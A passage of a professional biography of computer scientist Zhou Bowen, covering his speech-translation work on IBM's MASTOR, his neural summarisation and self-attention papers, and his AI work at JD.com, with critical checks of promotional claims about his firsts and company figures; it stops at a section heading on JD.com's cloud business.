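# Zhou Bowen: a professional biography, from IBM Research and JD.com to Shanghai AI Laboratory

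## Education and speech translation at IBM, 1997 to about 2010

Zhou Bowen (周伯文, usually written Bowen Zhou in English) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on speech and language processing. He spent fourteen years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com, then became a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and founded a startup, Frontis. Since April 2024 he has been director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that develops the Intern family of models and evaluates AI risks. The dates in the table come from his Tsinghua faculty page, *Bowen Zhou*, and his professorial title comes from a second Tsinghua page, *周伯文*.

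| Dates | Organisation | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 to September 2017 | IBM Research and IBM Watson Group | Research scientist, rising to director, at IBM Research; chief scientist of the Watson Group |
| September 2017 to November 2021 | JD.com | Senior vice president; chairman of the technology committee; president of JD Cloud & AI; founding dean of the AI research institute |
| After JD.com | Tsinghua University | Huiyan Chair Professor, Department of Electronic Engineering |
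| From December 2021 | Frontis | Founder |
| From April 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Director and chief scientist |

### Education

Zhou studied electronic engineering at the University of Science and Technology of China from 1991 to 1996. He then took a master's at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, finishing in 1999, in information and signal processing. He earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he studied from 1999 to 2003. These years come from *Bowen Zhou*, a page on the website of his research centre at Tsinghua University.

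His university profiles list neither a thesis title nor a supervisor. His supervisor was most likely John Hansen, a speech engineer who taught at Colorado from 1999 to 2005 and coordinated its Robust Speech Processing Group, according to University of Texas at Dallas' *John H. L. Hansen, Ph.D*. Hansen is the first and Zhou the third of eight authors on *SpeechFind* (Hansen, Huang and colleagues, 2005), a paper on spoken document retrieval, which means finding passages in recorded speech. *SpeechFind* applies the technique to an archive of speeches and news broadcasts, with samples dating back to an 1893 recording of an American president. Old recordings are difficult for speech recognisers, as are recordings from cheap microphones, a problem Zhou later encountered at IBM.

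Zhou was in the first year of his master's degree, and already working on speech, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. He told Yuchuan Wang, who profiled him for JD.com's corporate blog in 2020, that the news shocked him and that he wondered what such computing power could do if a machine also understood language. "Joining IBM was my dream," he said, adding that his office turned out to be on the same floor as the Deep Blue team. He gave this account to his employer's publicity staff more than twenty years later, but the dates fit it.

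### How a speech translator works

At IBM, Zhou worked on speech-to-speech translation, in which a system recognises the words spoken in one language, translates them and synthesises speech in another. A separate program performs each step, and its output is uncertain.

The first step is speech recognition, in which the program measures the sound frequencies in short slices of speech and compares them with statistical models of the language's sounds. IBM used hidden Markov models, which treat each speech sound as a short chain of states (three, in IBM's case) and give the probability that each state would produce the measured frequencies. Many word sequences sound alike, so the program also needs a language model, which scores how likely the words are to follow one another. To build the usual kind, an n-gram model, the computer goes through a large body of conversation and "counts how many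 times a word occurred after a given word", as IBM's speech chief David Nahamoo told the Star-Ledger (Coughlin 2007, *An offer that won't easily translate*). The recogniser searches for the word sequence with the best combined score from the sound and language models.

A statistical translation program learns from sentences paired with their translations. Given a source sentence, it estimates the probability of each possible translation and outputs the most probable one. The last step is speech synthesis, which in the 2000s mostly meant joining pieces of recorded speech. Coughlin reported that IBM made MASTOR's Arabic voice by cutting up 7,000 phrases that Max Tahir, a former army interpreter from Iraqi Kurdistan, had recorded over two weeks.

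When the steps run in sequence, the translator also translates the recogniser's errors. IBM accepted this because it could reuse good recognisers and synthesisers and concentrate on the problems specific to speech translation.

### What IBM's team had to solve

IBM built MASTOR, the Multilingual Automatic Speech-to-Speech Translator, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. It grew out of an earlier IBM program for booking air travel. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2006) give the fullest short account of it in *IBM MASTOR SYSTEM*. DARPA wanted a two-way translator that soldiers, medics and aid workers could use for medical triage and what the military calls force protection. Devices already in the field played back fixed phrases. MASTOR had to handle free conversation, in which the person answering often strays from the expected topics even if the soldier keeps to them.

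It also had to run on a handheld computer, which at the time might have a 256 MHz processor and 64 MB of memory. The programs, statistical models and working data had to fit in that memory and run fast enough for conversation, so much of the engineering involved reducing the system's size and computation. For colloquial Arabic, the team used about 60,000 Gaussian distributions (the bell curves such a recogniser uses to model each sound) on the laptop and 28,000 on the handheld, and it pruned rare word sequences to reduce the handheld's language model to 10 MB.

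Arabic was harder to recognise than English or Mandarin. The team had about 50 hours of recorded speech in the Arabic dialect, compared with more than 200 hours from about 2,000 speakers for each of the other two languages. Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, and the dialect had no settled spelling. Gao and colleagues tried restoring the vowels automatically, but this did not help. They reduced the word error rate slightly, from 36.7% to 35.8%, by modelling the letters directly and letting one of them, alif, stand for two different sounds depending on its place in the word. That still left roughly one error for every three words before translation began. Splitting words into prefix, stem and suffix shrank the vocabulary by about 30%.

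### Translating by concept and by phrase

MASTOR had two translation methods. In the concept-based one the program works out what the speaker means before it chooses any words. Let W be the source sentence, C the concepts in it, S the concepts as the target language would arrange them, and A a possible translation. The system looks for the A that gives the largest value of

Σ p(C | W) × p(S | C, W) × p(A | S, C, W)

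where the sum runs over all the possible C and S. A semantic parser estimates the first factor. Given "call a doctor", it might find a request and a person. A second model arranges those concepts for Chinese, and a third picks the Chinese words. Since thousands of sentences share a small stock of concepts, the method can get by with fewer translated sentences, but people must first label the concepts in the training text. The earlier IBM papers on this route have Liang Gu, another member of the team, as first author.

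Zhou's papers are about the phrase-based route, which needs translated sentences but no labels. It relies on the weighted finite-state transducer, a network of states whose arrows turn input symbols into output symbols at a cost, so that translating means finding the cheapest path. A low cost stands for a high probability. Three transducers do the work. P groups the source words into phrases, T replaces each phrase with one in the target language, and W (here a transducer, no longer the source sentence) breaks the new phrases back into words. IBM's team combined them as

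M = Min(Min(Det(P) ∘ T) ∘ W)

The sign ∘ means composition, in which the output of one transducer becomes the input of the next. Det (determinisation) rebuilds a network so that no state has two arrows for the same input. Min (minimisation) merges equivalent states to keep the network small.

None of this depends on what the user will say, so the team could do it all in advance, which was new. Earlier systems kept several transducers and composed them while the user waited. In *FOLSOM*, Zhou, Chen and Gao (2006) instead stored the whole translation model as one optimised network, M. When someone speaks, the device only has to find the best-scoring path through I ∘ M ∘ L, where I is the input sentence and L is the language model of the target language.

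Translating "call a doctor" into Chinese shows how the search works. The costs below are invented for this example.

| Path | Cost in M | Cost in L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| call → *dǎ diànhuà* (telephone); a doctor → *yīshēng* | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| call → *jiào* (summon); a doctor → *yīshēng* | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| call → *jiào*; a → *yí ge*; doctor → *yīshēng* | 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

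The first path has the lowest penalty under the translation model alone, because "call" most often means "telephone". But Chinese speakers do not put those words in that order, so the language model gives that path a high penalty, and *jiào yīshēng* has the lowest total. The program does not need to follow all three paths to the end. Once it has read "doctor", all three have used the same input and reached the same point in M. If L considers only the previous word, they are also in the same state in L, because each ends in *yīshēng*. Anything that follows would add the same penalty to all three, so the program merges them and keeps the one with a total of 2.2.

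In a long sentence, this merging happens at every step. The program also drops paths that score far worse than the best one and limits how many it keeps. The handheld's processor had no hardware for floating-point numbers, so the team wrote the search in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled whole numbers. For example, 2.2 might be stored as 220, so the program can add scores using ordinary integer addition.

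Gao and colleagues reported translation speeds of up to thousands of words a second on a PC and about a hundred on a handheld. People speak two or three words a second, so the translation step no longer kept users waiting. But these figures cover only that step, and the MASTOR paper gives no score for translation quality.

### Trials in Iraq and IBM's offer

The military tested MASTOR in the field from October 2006. US Joint Forces Command put the software on 35 rugged laptops for the Army Medical Department, Special Operations Command and the Marines, according to Speech Technology's *U.S. Forces in Iraq Use IBM Speech Translation Technology*. Some laptops stayed in the United States for training, and the rest were for hospitals, work with Iraqi security forces and everyday dealings with civilians. The command had already sent out about 35 copies of IraqComm, a rival system from the research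 institute SRI International, in January 2006, according to Nextgov's *Military works to bridge the language gap* (2006).

MASTOR's performance is hard to judge because the accuracy figures come from IBM. The company told Nextgov that the program reached 80 to 90% "grammatical accuracy", and told Coughlin that it reached at least 80% in a quiet room, with calm speech on topics set beforehand. Both figures are hard to reconcile with an Arabic recogniser that got a third of the words wrong, although they don't measure the same thing as its error rate, and a listener can often understand a sentence that contains errors. In the demonstration Coughlin watched, the program turned "AK-47s" into "Kalashnikovs", the word Iraqis use, but turned a question about a radiologist into "Where is the employee?" Wayne Richards of Joint Forces Command said in October 2006 that every test so far had taken place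 without much background noise, and that a system for all conditions might be three years away.

An IBM vice president told IT World Canada that about 25 of the copies were in use in Iraq by April 2007, all in noncombat settings. That month IBM's chief executive, Samuel Palmisano, wrote to President Bush offering to give US forces 10,000 copies of the software and 1,000 devices to run it, with training and support. The package was worth about $45 million. Employees back from military service had told Palmisano that the troops were badly short of interpreters, and an employee's son, Sergeant Mark Ecker Jr., had just lost both legs to a bomb in Ramadi.

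The gift was awkward because the Pentagon was still testing MASTOR against IraqComm for a possible purchase. John Pike, a military analyst, told the Associated Press that a gift this large might make MASTOR the favourite for later contracts because so many people would already be using it, but that he would find it hard to criticise anything that got troops the tool sooner (*IBM Gives Feds $45M in Translation Tech*, Redmond Channel Partner, 2007). IBM's head of federal sales replied that the government never lets itself depend on one supplier. The Register's *IBM donates Arabic translation devices and software to US gov* (2007) reported that Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had publicly thanked the company, but his spokesman said the reply "does not constitute acceptance" and that lawyers were looking for a legal way to take the gift.

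They were still looking on 20 May 2007, when Coughlin's article appeared, and there is no sign that the Pentagon ever took delivery. In October 2008, Mac Pherson, Rollis and Zehmisch (2008), of the Army's language office, wrote in *Meeting Army Foreign Language Requirements with the Aid of Machine Translation* that the Army's own translation programme had nothing ready to field. They also wrote that the commercial speech translators the Army had issued since 2005 had had mixed success. They did not mention a donation from IBM.

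### The "world's first" claim

Wang's profile for JD.com credits Zhou with much more than a share in MASTOR. It states that in 2003 he developed the world's first embedded, large-vocabulary, two-way, real-time speech translation system, which worked without a network connection.

*Two-way speech-to-speech translation on handheld devices* (Zhou, Dechelotte and Gao, 2004) describes a translator between English and Chinese that had a large-vocabulary recogniser and ran in real time entirely on an off-the-shelf handheld. Zhou was central to the system and is the paper's first author. The paper dates from October 2004, nineteen months after he joined IBM, so a working version in 2003 is quite possible.

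JD.com's use of "first" is harder to support. The Japanese company NEC had published a two-way translator between Japanese and English for handheld computers in October 2002, five months before Zhou started at IBM. *An automatic speech translation system on PDAs for travel conversation* (Isotani, Yamabana and colleagues, 2002) describes it as having a large-vocabulary continuous speech recogniser, which is almost the same wording as JD.com's. The abstract gives no speed, so whether the system ran in "real time" is perhaps arguable. But NEC had built the handheld software for a user trial at Narita Airport that same year, according to *Development of Speech Translation for Hand-held Devices* (Okumura, 2003), and travellers were unlikely to tolerate a slow translator.

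In September 2003 a group from Carnegie Mellon University and three small companies also presented a two-way English and Egyptian Arabic translator, which ran on a Compaq handheld with a 206 MHz processor. Waibel, Badran and colleagues (2003) reported in *Speechalator* that it answered within two or three seconds and could run without a server. It handled only medical interviews, with hundreds of sentence types, so it was arguably not a large-vocabulary system. At the same conference Franco, Zheng and colleagues (2003), in *Development of phrase translation systems for handheld computers*, presented SRI's handheld translators, one of which worked in both directions between English and Pashto, though only for a limited set of phrases. IBM's system was more ambitious than either of these. It may have been the first of its kind for English and Chinese, but the JD.com profile makes the claim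 without that limit, and NEC's paper alone disproves the broader claim.

The profile also leaves out Zhou's colleagues. Coughlin reported that Yuqing Gao, a researcher from Beijing, proposed MASTOR in 2000 for business travellers between Chinese and English, and that the project turned to Arabic after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Work began in 2001, two years before Zhou arrived. When the laptops went to Iraq, Gao spoke for the project as its manager in InternetNews's *How to Say ‘Don’t Shoot’ in Iraq*. She is the first of eleven authors on the 2006 system paper and a co-author of Zhou's handheld and transducer papers. In *Recent advances of IBM’s handheld speech translation system*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2006) extended the handheld system from Chinese on embedded Linux to colloquial Arabic on Windows CE, with new translation modules and a quick way of adapting to a new speaker.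 Zhou's own contribution is clearest in the first handheld version and the fast phrase search, where he is first author.

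## Neural language research and the Watson Group, about 2010 to 2017

After MASTOR, Zhou kept working on translation for several years. In 2013 he and his colleagues were still publishing on how statistical translation systems should reorder words. By 2015 his papers were about neural networks, which represent words as lists of numbers and learn from examples how to combine them. He used them to classify sentences and to match questions with answers.

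The dates of his promotions are less certain than those of his papers. The fullest account is an undated biography at HKUST(GZ), the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which looks like an older IBM text with his JD.com job added at the top. It dates his appointment as chief scientist of the Watson Group to "April last year" and his launch of AI Foundations, a laboratory for core machine learning within IBM Research, to January 2017. "Last year" probably means 2016. It would mean 2017 if the whole text dated from 2018, but the biography places the Watson appointment before the laboratory's launch.

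As chief scientist, Zhou had to align the group's research with IBM's technical strategy and the work of IBM Research. He was also a Distinguished Engineer, a senior technical rank at IBM, and sat on Watson's executive team. Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *ZHOU, Bowen* lists the same posts without dates. Both texts probably came from Zhou, so the dates come from him rather than from IBM. He directed AI Foundations for about eight months before leaving for JD.com. Zhou told Wang that, towards the end of his time at IBM, the former research leader of the Deep Blue team reported to him.

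### The Watson Group and its products

IBM announced the Watson Group on 9 January 2014 as a business unit to sell AI services under the name of Watson, the machine that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The unit had a budget of more than $1 billion over several years, 2,000 employees and a new headquarters in New York's East Village, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM invests $1 billion in revolutionary Watson cognitive computing engine* (2014). CRN's *IBM Creates $1 Billion Watson Group* adds that $100 million was for investing in startups and other businesses building on Watson.

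The new group took in the team that had first worked on Watson, according to DBTA's *IBM Watson Goes to Work in NYC's Silicon Alley*, but nothing suggests that Zhou belonged to that team. Wang's profile credits him generously for other work but doesn't mention any part in building the quiz machine. Zhou's place in the Watson Group is much better documented, since his 2016 paper on summarisation and *Bowen Zhou 0006*, in the computer science bibliography dblp, both list IBM Watson as his employer. He was one of several leaders there. David Kenny had run the group since February 2016, and Ruchir Puri was Watson's chief technology officer and chief architect from 2016 to 2019, according to IBM Research's *Ruchir Puri*.

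Wang credits Zhou and his team with launching two products, Watson Natural Language Understanding and Watson Assistant. The first analyzes text that developers send it, identifying, for example, the people and companies mentioned. IBM's release notes for a related product show that Natural Language Understanding was running by February 2017, while Zhou was still at IBM. But it replaced an older service, AlchemyLanguage (Devarajan, 2017, *Retirement of AlchemyAPI service*), which came from a company IBM had bought (Fierce Biotech, *IBM Acquires AlchemyAPI, Enhancing Watson's Deep Learning Capabilities*). It is unclear how much of the new service Zhou's team developed.

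Watson Assistant lets a company build a program that answers its customers. The company supplies sample requests, and the service trains a model to recognise what a customer wants. The program then asks for any missing details and carries out the request, or searches the company's existing answers. IBM introduced Watson Assistant on 20 March 2018 (Klie, 2018, *IBM Launches Watson Assistant*), six months after Zhou left, so he cannot have launched it under that name. It was previously called Watson Conversation, according to TechRadar's *IBM Watson smart assistant rises to answer Alexa and Google Assistant*, and his team may well have worked on that. IBM still sells both products, the second as watsonx Assistant.

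The Watson business had a mixed record. In October 2015, on the day IBM announced another $1 billion for a consulting arm, Fortune (2015) judged that the company was still looking for ways to make money from Watson. A year later Leaf (2016), in *IBM Watson*, wrote that thousands of companies in at least 20 industries were using Watson. By December 2018, SiliconANGLE (2018) wrote, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had overshadowed IBM's AI work in the public imagination. Zhou was chief scientist for perhaps seventeen months of this period, and he worked on research rather than sales.

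### Summarising the news

Two of Zhou's most cited papers, both with his IBM colleague Ramesh Nallapati as first author, are about summarising documents. They use recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that carries information about the words so far. In translation, one such network (the encoder) processes the source sentence and another (the decoder) produces the translation.

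But information from distant words faded along the way. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention, which gives the decoder access to every position in the source, as *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) explains. Before producing each word, the decoder scores all the source positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted sum of their hidden states.

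In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues applied this translation network to abstractive summarisation, in which the program writes new sentences instead of copying them from the article. Their additions included a switch that let the decoder copy a word from the article when its own vocabulary lacked it, as often happens with names, and a mechanism that weighted whole sentences as well as single words.

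They trained the network on about 3.8 million news items from the Gigaword collection to write a headline from each item's opening sentence or two. ROUGE, the standard measure, counts how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. On single words, their best model scored 35.3, against 33.8 for the strongest earlier system. On the smaller DUC 2004 test, it was slightly behind that system on single words (28.6 against 29.0) but ahead on word pairs (9.4 against 8.3). Models with high scores could still get the meaning wrong. Given a report that broccoli sprouts contain a chemical that kills a dangerous bacterium, one of their best models wrote "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria".

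The team also made a new dataset by joining the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail print with their stories into summaries. It had 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53. The network tended to repeat itself in these longer summaries. The team used a method from another paper to lower the network's attention on passages it had already used, which raised the single-word score from 32.5 to 35.5.

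Zhou's departmental page at Tsinghua University calls this paper the "First attention-based seq2seq for abstractive summarization" (a sequence-to-sequence, or seq2seq, model turns one string of words into another). The paper itself contradicts that, crediting Rush and colleagues with an attention-based summariser in 2015 and Chopra and colleagues with one that had a recurrent decoder. It says it starts from the same framework as Hu and colleagues, who had used recurrent networks for both the encoder and the decoder to summarise Chinese text. Its additions to that framework and its use of an English dataset were new.

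In Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou (2016), in *SummaRuNNer*, the program selects sentences from the article instead of writing its own. One recurrent layer goes through the words of each sentence and a second goes through the sentences. The program then visits each sentence again and computes

P(include) = σ(content + salience − redundancy + position + b)

The content term scores the sentence alone, salience compares it with the whole document, and redundancy compares it with what the summary already contains. Position reflects where the sentence appears in the article, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Because the terms are separate, a user can see why the program chose a sentence. The dataset had no examples of correct choices for training, so the team created them by adding sentences to a summary one at a time for as long as its ROUGE score against the human summary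 kept rising.

| Method, on CNN and Daily Mail stories | Single words | Word pairs | Longest shared sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 |
| Abstractive network of 2016 | 35.5 | 13.3 | 32.7 |
| SummaRuNNer | 39.6 | 16.2 | 35.3 |

SummaRuNNer easily beat the earlier network but barely beat copying the first three sentences, and it scored slightly below that baseline on the last measure. The baseline is hard to beat because news stories put the main facts first. SummaRuNNer's advantage was larger for 75-byte summaries (26.2 against 21.9 on single words). On a different news collection, DUC 2002, older graph-based methods did better.

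Many researchers went on to work on recurrent summarisers. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the field in 35 pages. Large language models have since replaced recurrent summarisers.

### Self-attention

The third paper, *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017), deals with sentence embedding, which turns a sentence of any length into a fixed-size set of numbers that a program can compare or classify. The usual method was to run a recurrent network over the sentence and keep its last hidden state, or take the average or maximum across all the states. Attention could pick out the important words, but earlier designs, including one from a 2016 paper Zhou co-wrote, needed a second text to guide it, such as the question that goes with an answer. A restaurant review has no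 such second text. The 2017 method computes the weights from the sentence itself, hence "self-attention".

Their recurrent network is a bidirectional LSTM, a type designed to retain information for longer, which goes through the sentence in both directions. It produces one hidden state per word, and these form the rows of a matrix H. The next two steps are

A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Hᵀ))

M = AH

W₁ and W₂ are matrices that the program adjusts during training and then keeps fixed. Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, and tanh squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. Each row of W₂ gives every word a score, and softmax turns each row's scores into positive weights that add to 1. A therefore has one column for each word and several rows (30 in the main experiments), each a different way of distributing attention over the sentence. M, the embedding, has one weighted sum of hidden states for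 each row of A.

A small example with invented values uses the review "great food, slow service", two rows of attention, and two numbers in each hidden state.

| Word | Hidden state | Weight in row 1 | Weight in row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| food | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| slow | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| service | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weights in row 1 could come from scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives about 7, 1, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 10. Multiplying each hidden state by its weight and adding the results gives (0.70, 0.22) for row 1 and (0.22, 0.70) for row 2, which keeps the praise and the complaint separate. A plain average of the four states would be (0.40, 0.40), which could equally describe a lukewarm review.

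Left alone, several rows may settle on the same words. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

Each entry of AAᵀ is the overlap between two rows, or between a row and itself, found by multiplying their weights word by word and adding the products. I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the bars and exponent mean squaring every entry of AAᵀ − I and adding the squares. In the example, each row's overlap with itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and the overlap between the two rows is 0.16. The penalty is 2 × 0.48² + 2 × 0.16², or about 0.51. If both rows had the weights of row 1, the overlap between them would be 0.52 and the penalty about 1.00. Because I has ones on its diagonal, the penalty also pushes each row to concentrate on few words.

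Lin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks.

| Task | Their accuracy | Best rival in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a Twitter user's age group from a tweet | 80.45% | 78.15% |
| Guess the number of stars from a Yelp review | 64.21% | 62.05% |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 84.4% | 84.6% |

According to the abstract, the method achieved a significant gain over other methods on all three tasks, but it came second on the third. Its lead on Yelp amounted to about 43 of the 2,000 test reviews. Without the penalty, accuracy on Yelp fell to 61.74%, below both of the simpler networks in the comparison. On the third task the penalty made little difference. The many rows made the model large, but cutting connections reduced the Yelp version from 55.3 million parameters to 4.1 million and lowered accuracy by only 0.35 percentage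 points.

### The Transformer claim

*Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in June 2017, three months after the self-attention paper appeared as a preprint. Zhou's profiles differ in how strongly they link the two papers. According to his research centre's page at Tsinghua University, his approach "anticipated some of the key ideas" of the Transformer. According to the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, it "laid a major foundation". His departmental page makes the strongest claim, crediting him with the "First task-agnostic self-attention and multi-head mechanisms", which the Transformer supposedly adopted.

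The two designs do have something important in common. Both apply softmax weights to the words of a single sentence, and both use several sets of weights at once, which Vaswani and colleagues called heads. But the Transformer's central formula is different:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each word has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The program scores each word's query against every word's key and divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them from growing too large. It then converts the scores into weights and computes a weighted sum of the values. In Lin and colleagues' method, the rows of W₂ serve as queries, but they are the same for every sentence.

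| | Lin and colleagues | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Learned in training, then fixed | Computed from each word |
| Recurrent network | Yes, underneath the attention | None |
| Result | A fixed number of vectors per sentence | A new vector for every word |
| Use of attention | Once, at the end | In every layer, with eight heads in the basic version |

Dropping the recurrent network mattered most in practice because it made training much faster. A recurrent network processes words one at a time, while the Transformer processes all the words of a training sentence in parallel. *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, an independent paper from 2018, classes the Transformer as a self-attention network and the other design as self-attention pooling, because it condenses a sentence instead of rewriting each word.

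The 2017 paper was also not the first on self-attention. Lin and colleagues cited Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata, who had published a method for attention within a sentence in January 2016. They also cited a question-answering paper by Peng Li and others, which they said used the same mechanism, developed at the same time. The description "task-agnostic" is also doubtful. The method suits many tasks, but Lin and colleagues listed its dependence on training for a particular task as a weakness.

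Vaswani and colleagues cited the paper as one of four examples of earlier self-attention, for "learning task-independent sentence representations". The citation shows that they knew of the paper, but not that they took their design from it. They credited Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with multi-head attention. Uszkoreit had also co-written a 2016 paper that used attention without a recurrent network, which looks like a closer ancestor. The research centre's statement that Zhou's work anticipated some of the ideas is fair, but the departmental page overstates the work's role with the words "first" and "adopted".

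The self-attention paper had more than 3,100 citations by August 2026, according to the research centre's page, and the two summarisation papers had more than 5,200 between them. The three papers account for about a quarter of the 31,000 citations to Zhou's more than 200 papers. He co-wrote all three. On the self-attention paper he is sixth of seven authors, after Zhouhan Lin, Minwei Feng, Cicero Nogueira dos Santos, Mo Yu and Bing Xiang, and before Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to introduce attention in 2014. Lin, the first author, came from Bengio's institute in Montreal and did the work as an intern at IBM Watson.

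## JD.com, Tsinghua University and the startup Frontis, 2017 to 2024

JD.com, then China's second-largest online retailer, hired Zhou in September 2017 to lead its AI work. Earlier that year its founder and chief executive, Richard Liu, had told his staff that the company would focus on only three things over the next 12 years: "technology, technology and technology". Yang (2021) recounted the speech in *In-Depth Report*, on the company's blog. Zhou became a vice president and reported directly to Liu. He had to run AI research, make the results usable across the company and sell them to other businesses.

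Zhou wanted to do research on a working business. He told Wang that he returned to China because it had "the richest AI application scenarios", and that JD.com had many of them in its retail, logistics and finance businesses.

At first he mostly recruited. "This year, I will focus on AI talent recruitment," he told Celia Chen for the South China Morning Post's *Late to the race, Chinese retailer JD.com sees artificial intelligence as central*. According to Techlife's *Another AI Daniel Returns To The Academic World*, a machine-translated Chinese news report, he brought in more than ten well-known researchers, including Xiaodong He and Tao Mei from Microsoft, and built a team of over 400 people. JD.com had set up units for robotics and supply-chain AI in 2016 and its engineers had worked on chatbots since 2012, so Techlife's claim that he built the team "from scratch" is overstated.

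### NeuHub and the research institute

JD.com launched NeuHub, its open AI platform, at a summit in Beijing on 15 April 2018. The platform offers language, speech and vision programs that other software can call over the internet. For example, a small shop with no AI researchers could have its website send NeuHub a photograph and get back the name of the product in it. At the summit Zhou described two other parts of the plan, a team to develop new business models with partners in other industries and a research institute to work with academics. He expected more than 80% of the ideas and projects to come from NeuHub, according to Coresight Research's *Key Takeaways from the JD.com AI Innovation Summit* (2018).

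Zhou was the institute's founding dean. He told the Australian Financial Review (*How Chinese e-commerce player is becoming an AI powerhouse*) that his new team had 26 papers accepted by mid-2018. Wang wrote that by 2020 Zhou and his team had published over 130 papers and won 12 international competitions. Techlife gives a lower figure, more than 110 papers, and names six of the wins. Two of the six were for estimating the positions of people's bodies in images, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. The CUHKSZ-JD AI Joint Laboratory, which JD.com set up with a university in Shenzhen, also lists those two. Another was on WikiHop, a reading test that requires a program to combine facts from several documents.

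Wang also reported that NeuHub had thousands of clients and received more than two billion requests a day. The request count is weak evidence of outside demand, because JD.com's own businesses also used the platform and the company did not say how many requests came from outside. According to the Peking University teaching case *京东智能客服* (Wang Hui, Weng Xi and colleagues, 2021), JD.com was chosen in August 2019 to lead a national supply-chain AI platform based on NeuHub.

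### How customer service became a product

JD.com opened its national customer-service centre in November 2009 in Suqian, Liu's home town. The staff answered the same questions all day, worked a lot of overtime and often quit. The centre grew from about 200 people to more than 10,000, according to the consultant Jeff Towson, and a JD.com executive told him that the company could not hire fast enough to keep up with sales. Wang Hui and colleagues write that work on an automated system began in 2012 under a manager called Liu Dan, five years before Zhou took over the project.

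Xiaodong He, deputy head of the research institute, led the newer part of the work, which was detecting emotion, and his team grew from 10 people to 300. The researchers began by watching JD.com's best service staff. He told Kidron (2021) for *In-depth Report* that they noticed the staff worked out how a customer felt, and responded to that, before trying to solve the problem. The chatbot had to do the same, and by April 2018, Coresight Research reported, it could detect the frustration of someone asking about a lost parcel and reply with an apology as well as a solution. It was already handling more than 90% of incoming inquiries.

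In *The JDDC Corpus*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) released more than a million of JD.com's customer-service conversations, containing 20 million utterances, for other researchers to use. They labelled what the customer wanted and tested programs that chose a reply from a stored collection and programs that wrote a new one. Zhou is the last of the paper's eight authors. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the dataset to illustrate the differences between completing a task such as a return, looking up a fact such as a delivery status, and answering a complaint with empathy.

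Zhou's team had fitted JD.com's own version of the system closely to the company's retail business. He compared that version to a Ferrari and said customers needed a Toyota Camry. To sell the system, the team divided it into modules, including the chatbot and the emotion detector, that clients could use without further development. Clients included the telephone company China Unicom and a hospital of Sichuan University.

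The city of Datong used it for a residents' hotline. The program answers first, handles the local dialect and transfers the call to a person when needed. JD.com reported that daily calls rose by 31.7% and that the hotline now answered all of them, whereas many had gone unanswered before.

In May 2020 a customer asked the chatbot how many sleeping pills it would take to end their life, and it passed the conversation to staff trained in counselling. Kidron wrote that such referrals had saved "tens of lives" but did not explain the count. *JD's Chatbot Lifesaving Program Selected as AI Application Example* (Cao, 2021) reports that China's cyberspace authority selected the programme as a model use of AI in April 2021.

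Zhou told Wang that the emotion-detecting service had helped improve user satisfaction by 57%, but he gave no starting level, period or method of measurement. If he meant the share of customers who were satisfied, it must have started below 64%, because a 57% rise from any higher level would exceed 100%. It is also doubtful that detecting emotion could have caused much of the rise. JD.com's rival Alibaba built a similar function into its own chatbot, and Song and colleagues reported in *An Emotional Comfort Framework for Improving User Satisfaction in E-Commerce Customer Service* that customers with negative emotions accounted for a little over 5% of visits. JD.com's share may have been different, but most people who contact a shop are probably not upset.

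Independent research on such systems is less favorable. In *中國電商平台客服的人工智能應用研究*, Fan and Han (2025) interviewed and observed customer service workers on Chinese shopping platforms. They found that AI replaced routine work well but could not handle complicated requests, and that relying on it heavily for emotional work did harm. They did not test JD.com's system separately.

JD.com also used AI to write product descriptions and vary them for different shoppers. This was closer to Zhou's research at IBM, where he had worked on programs that write summaries. Yang reported that tests showed views and clicks "1.4 times higher" than with shopping influencers' recommendations. This was another company figure with no details of the test.

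### The cloud business and its results

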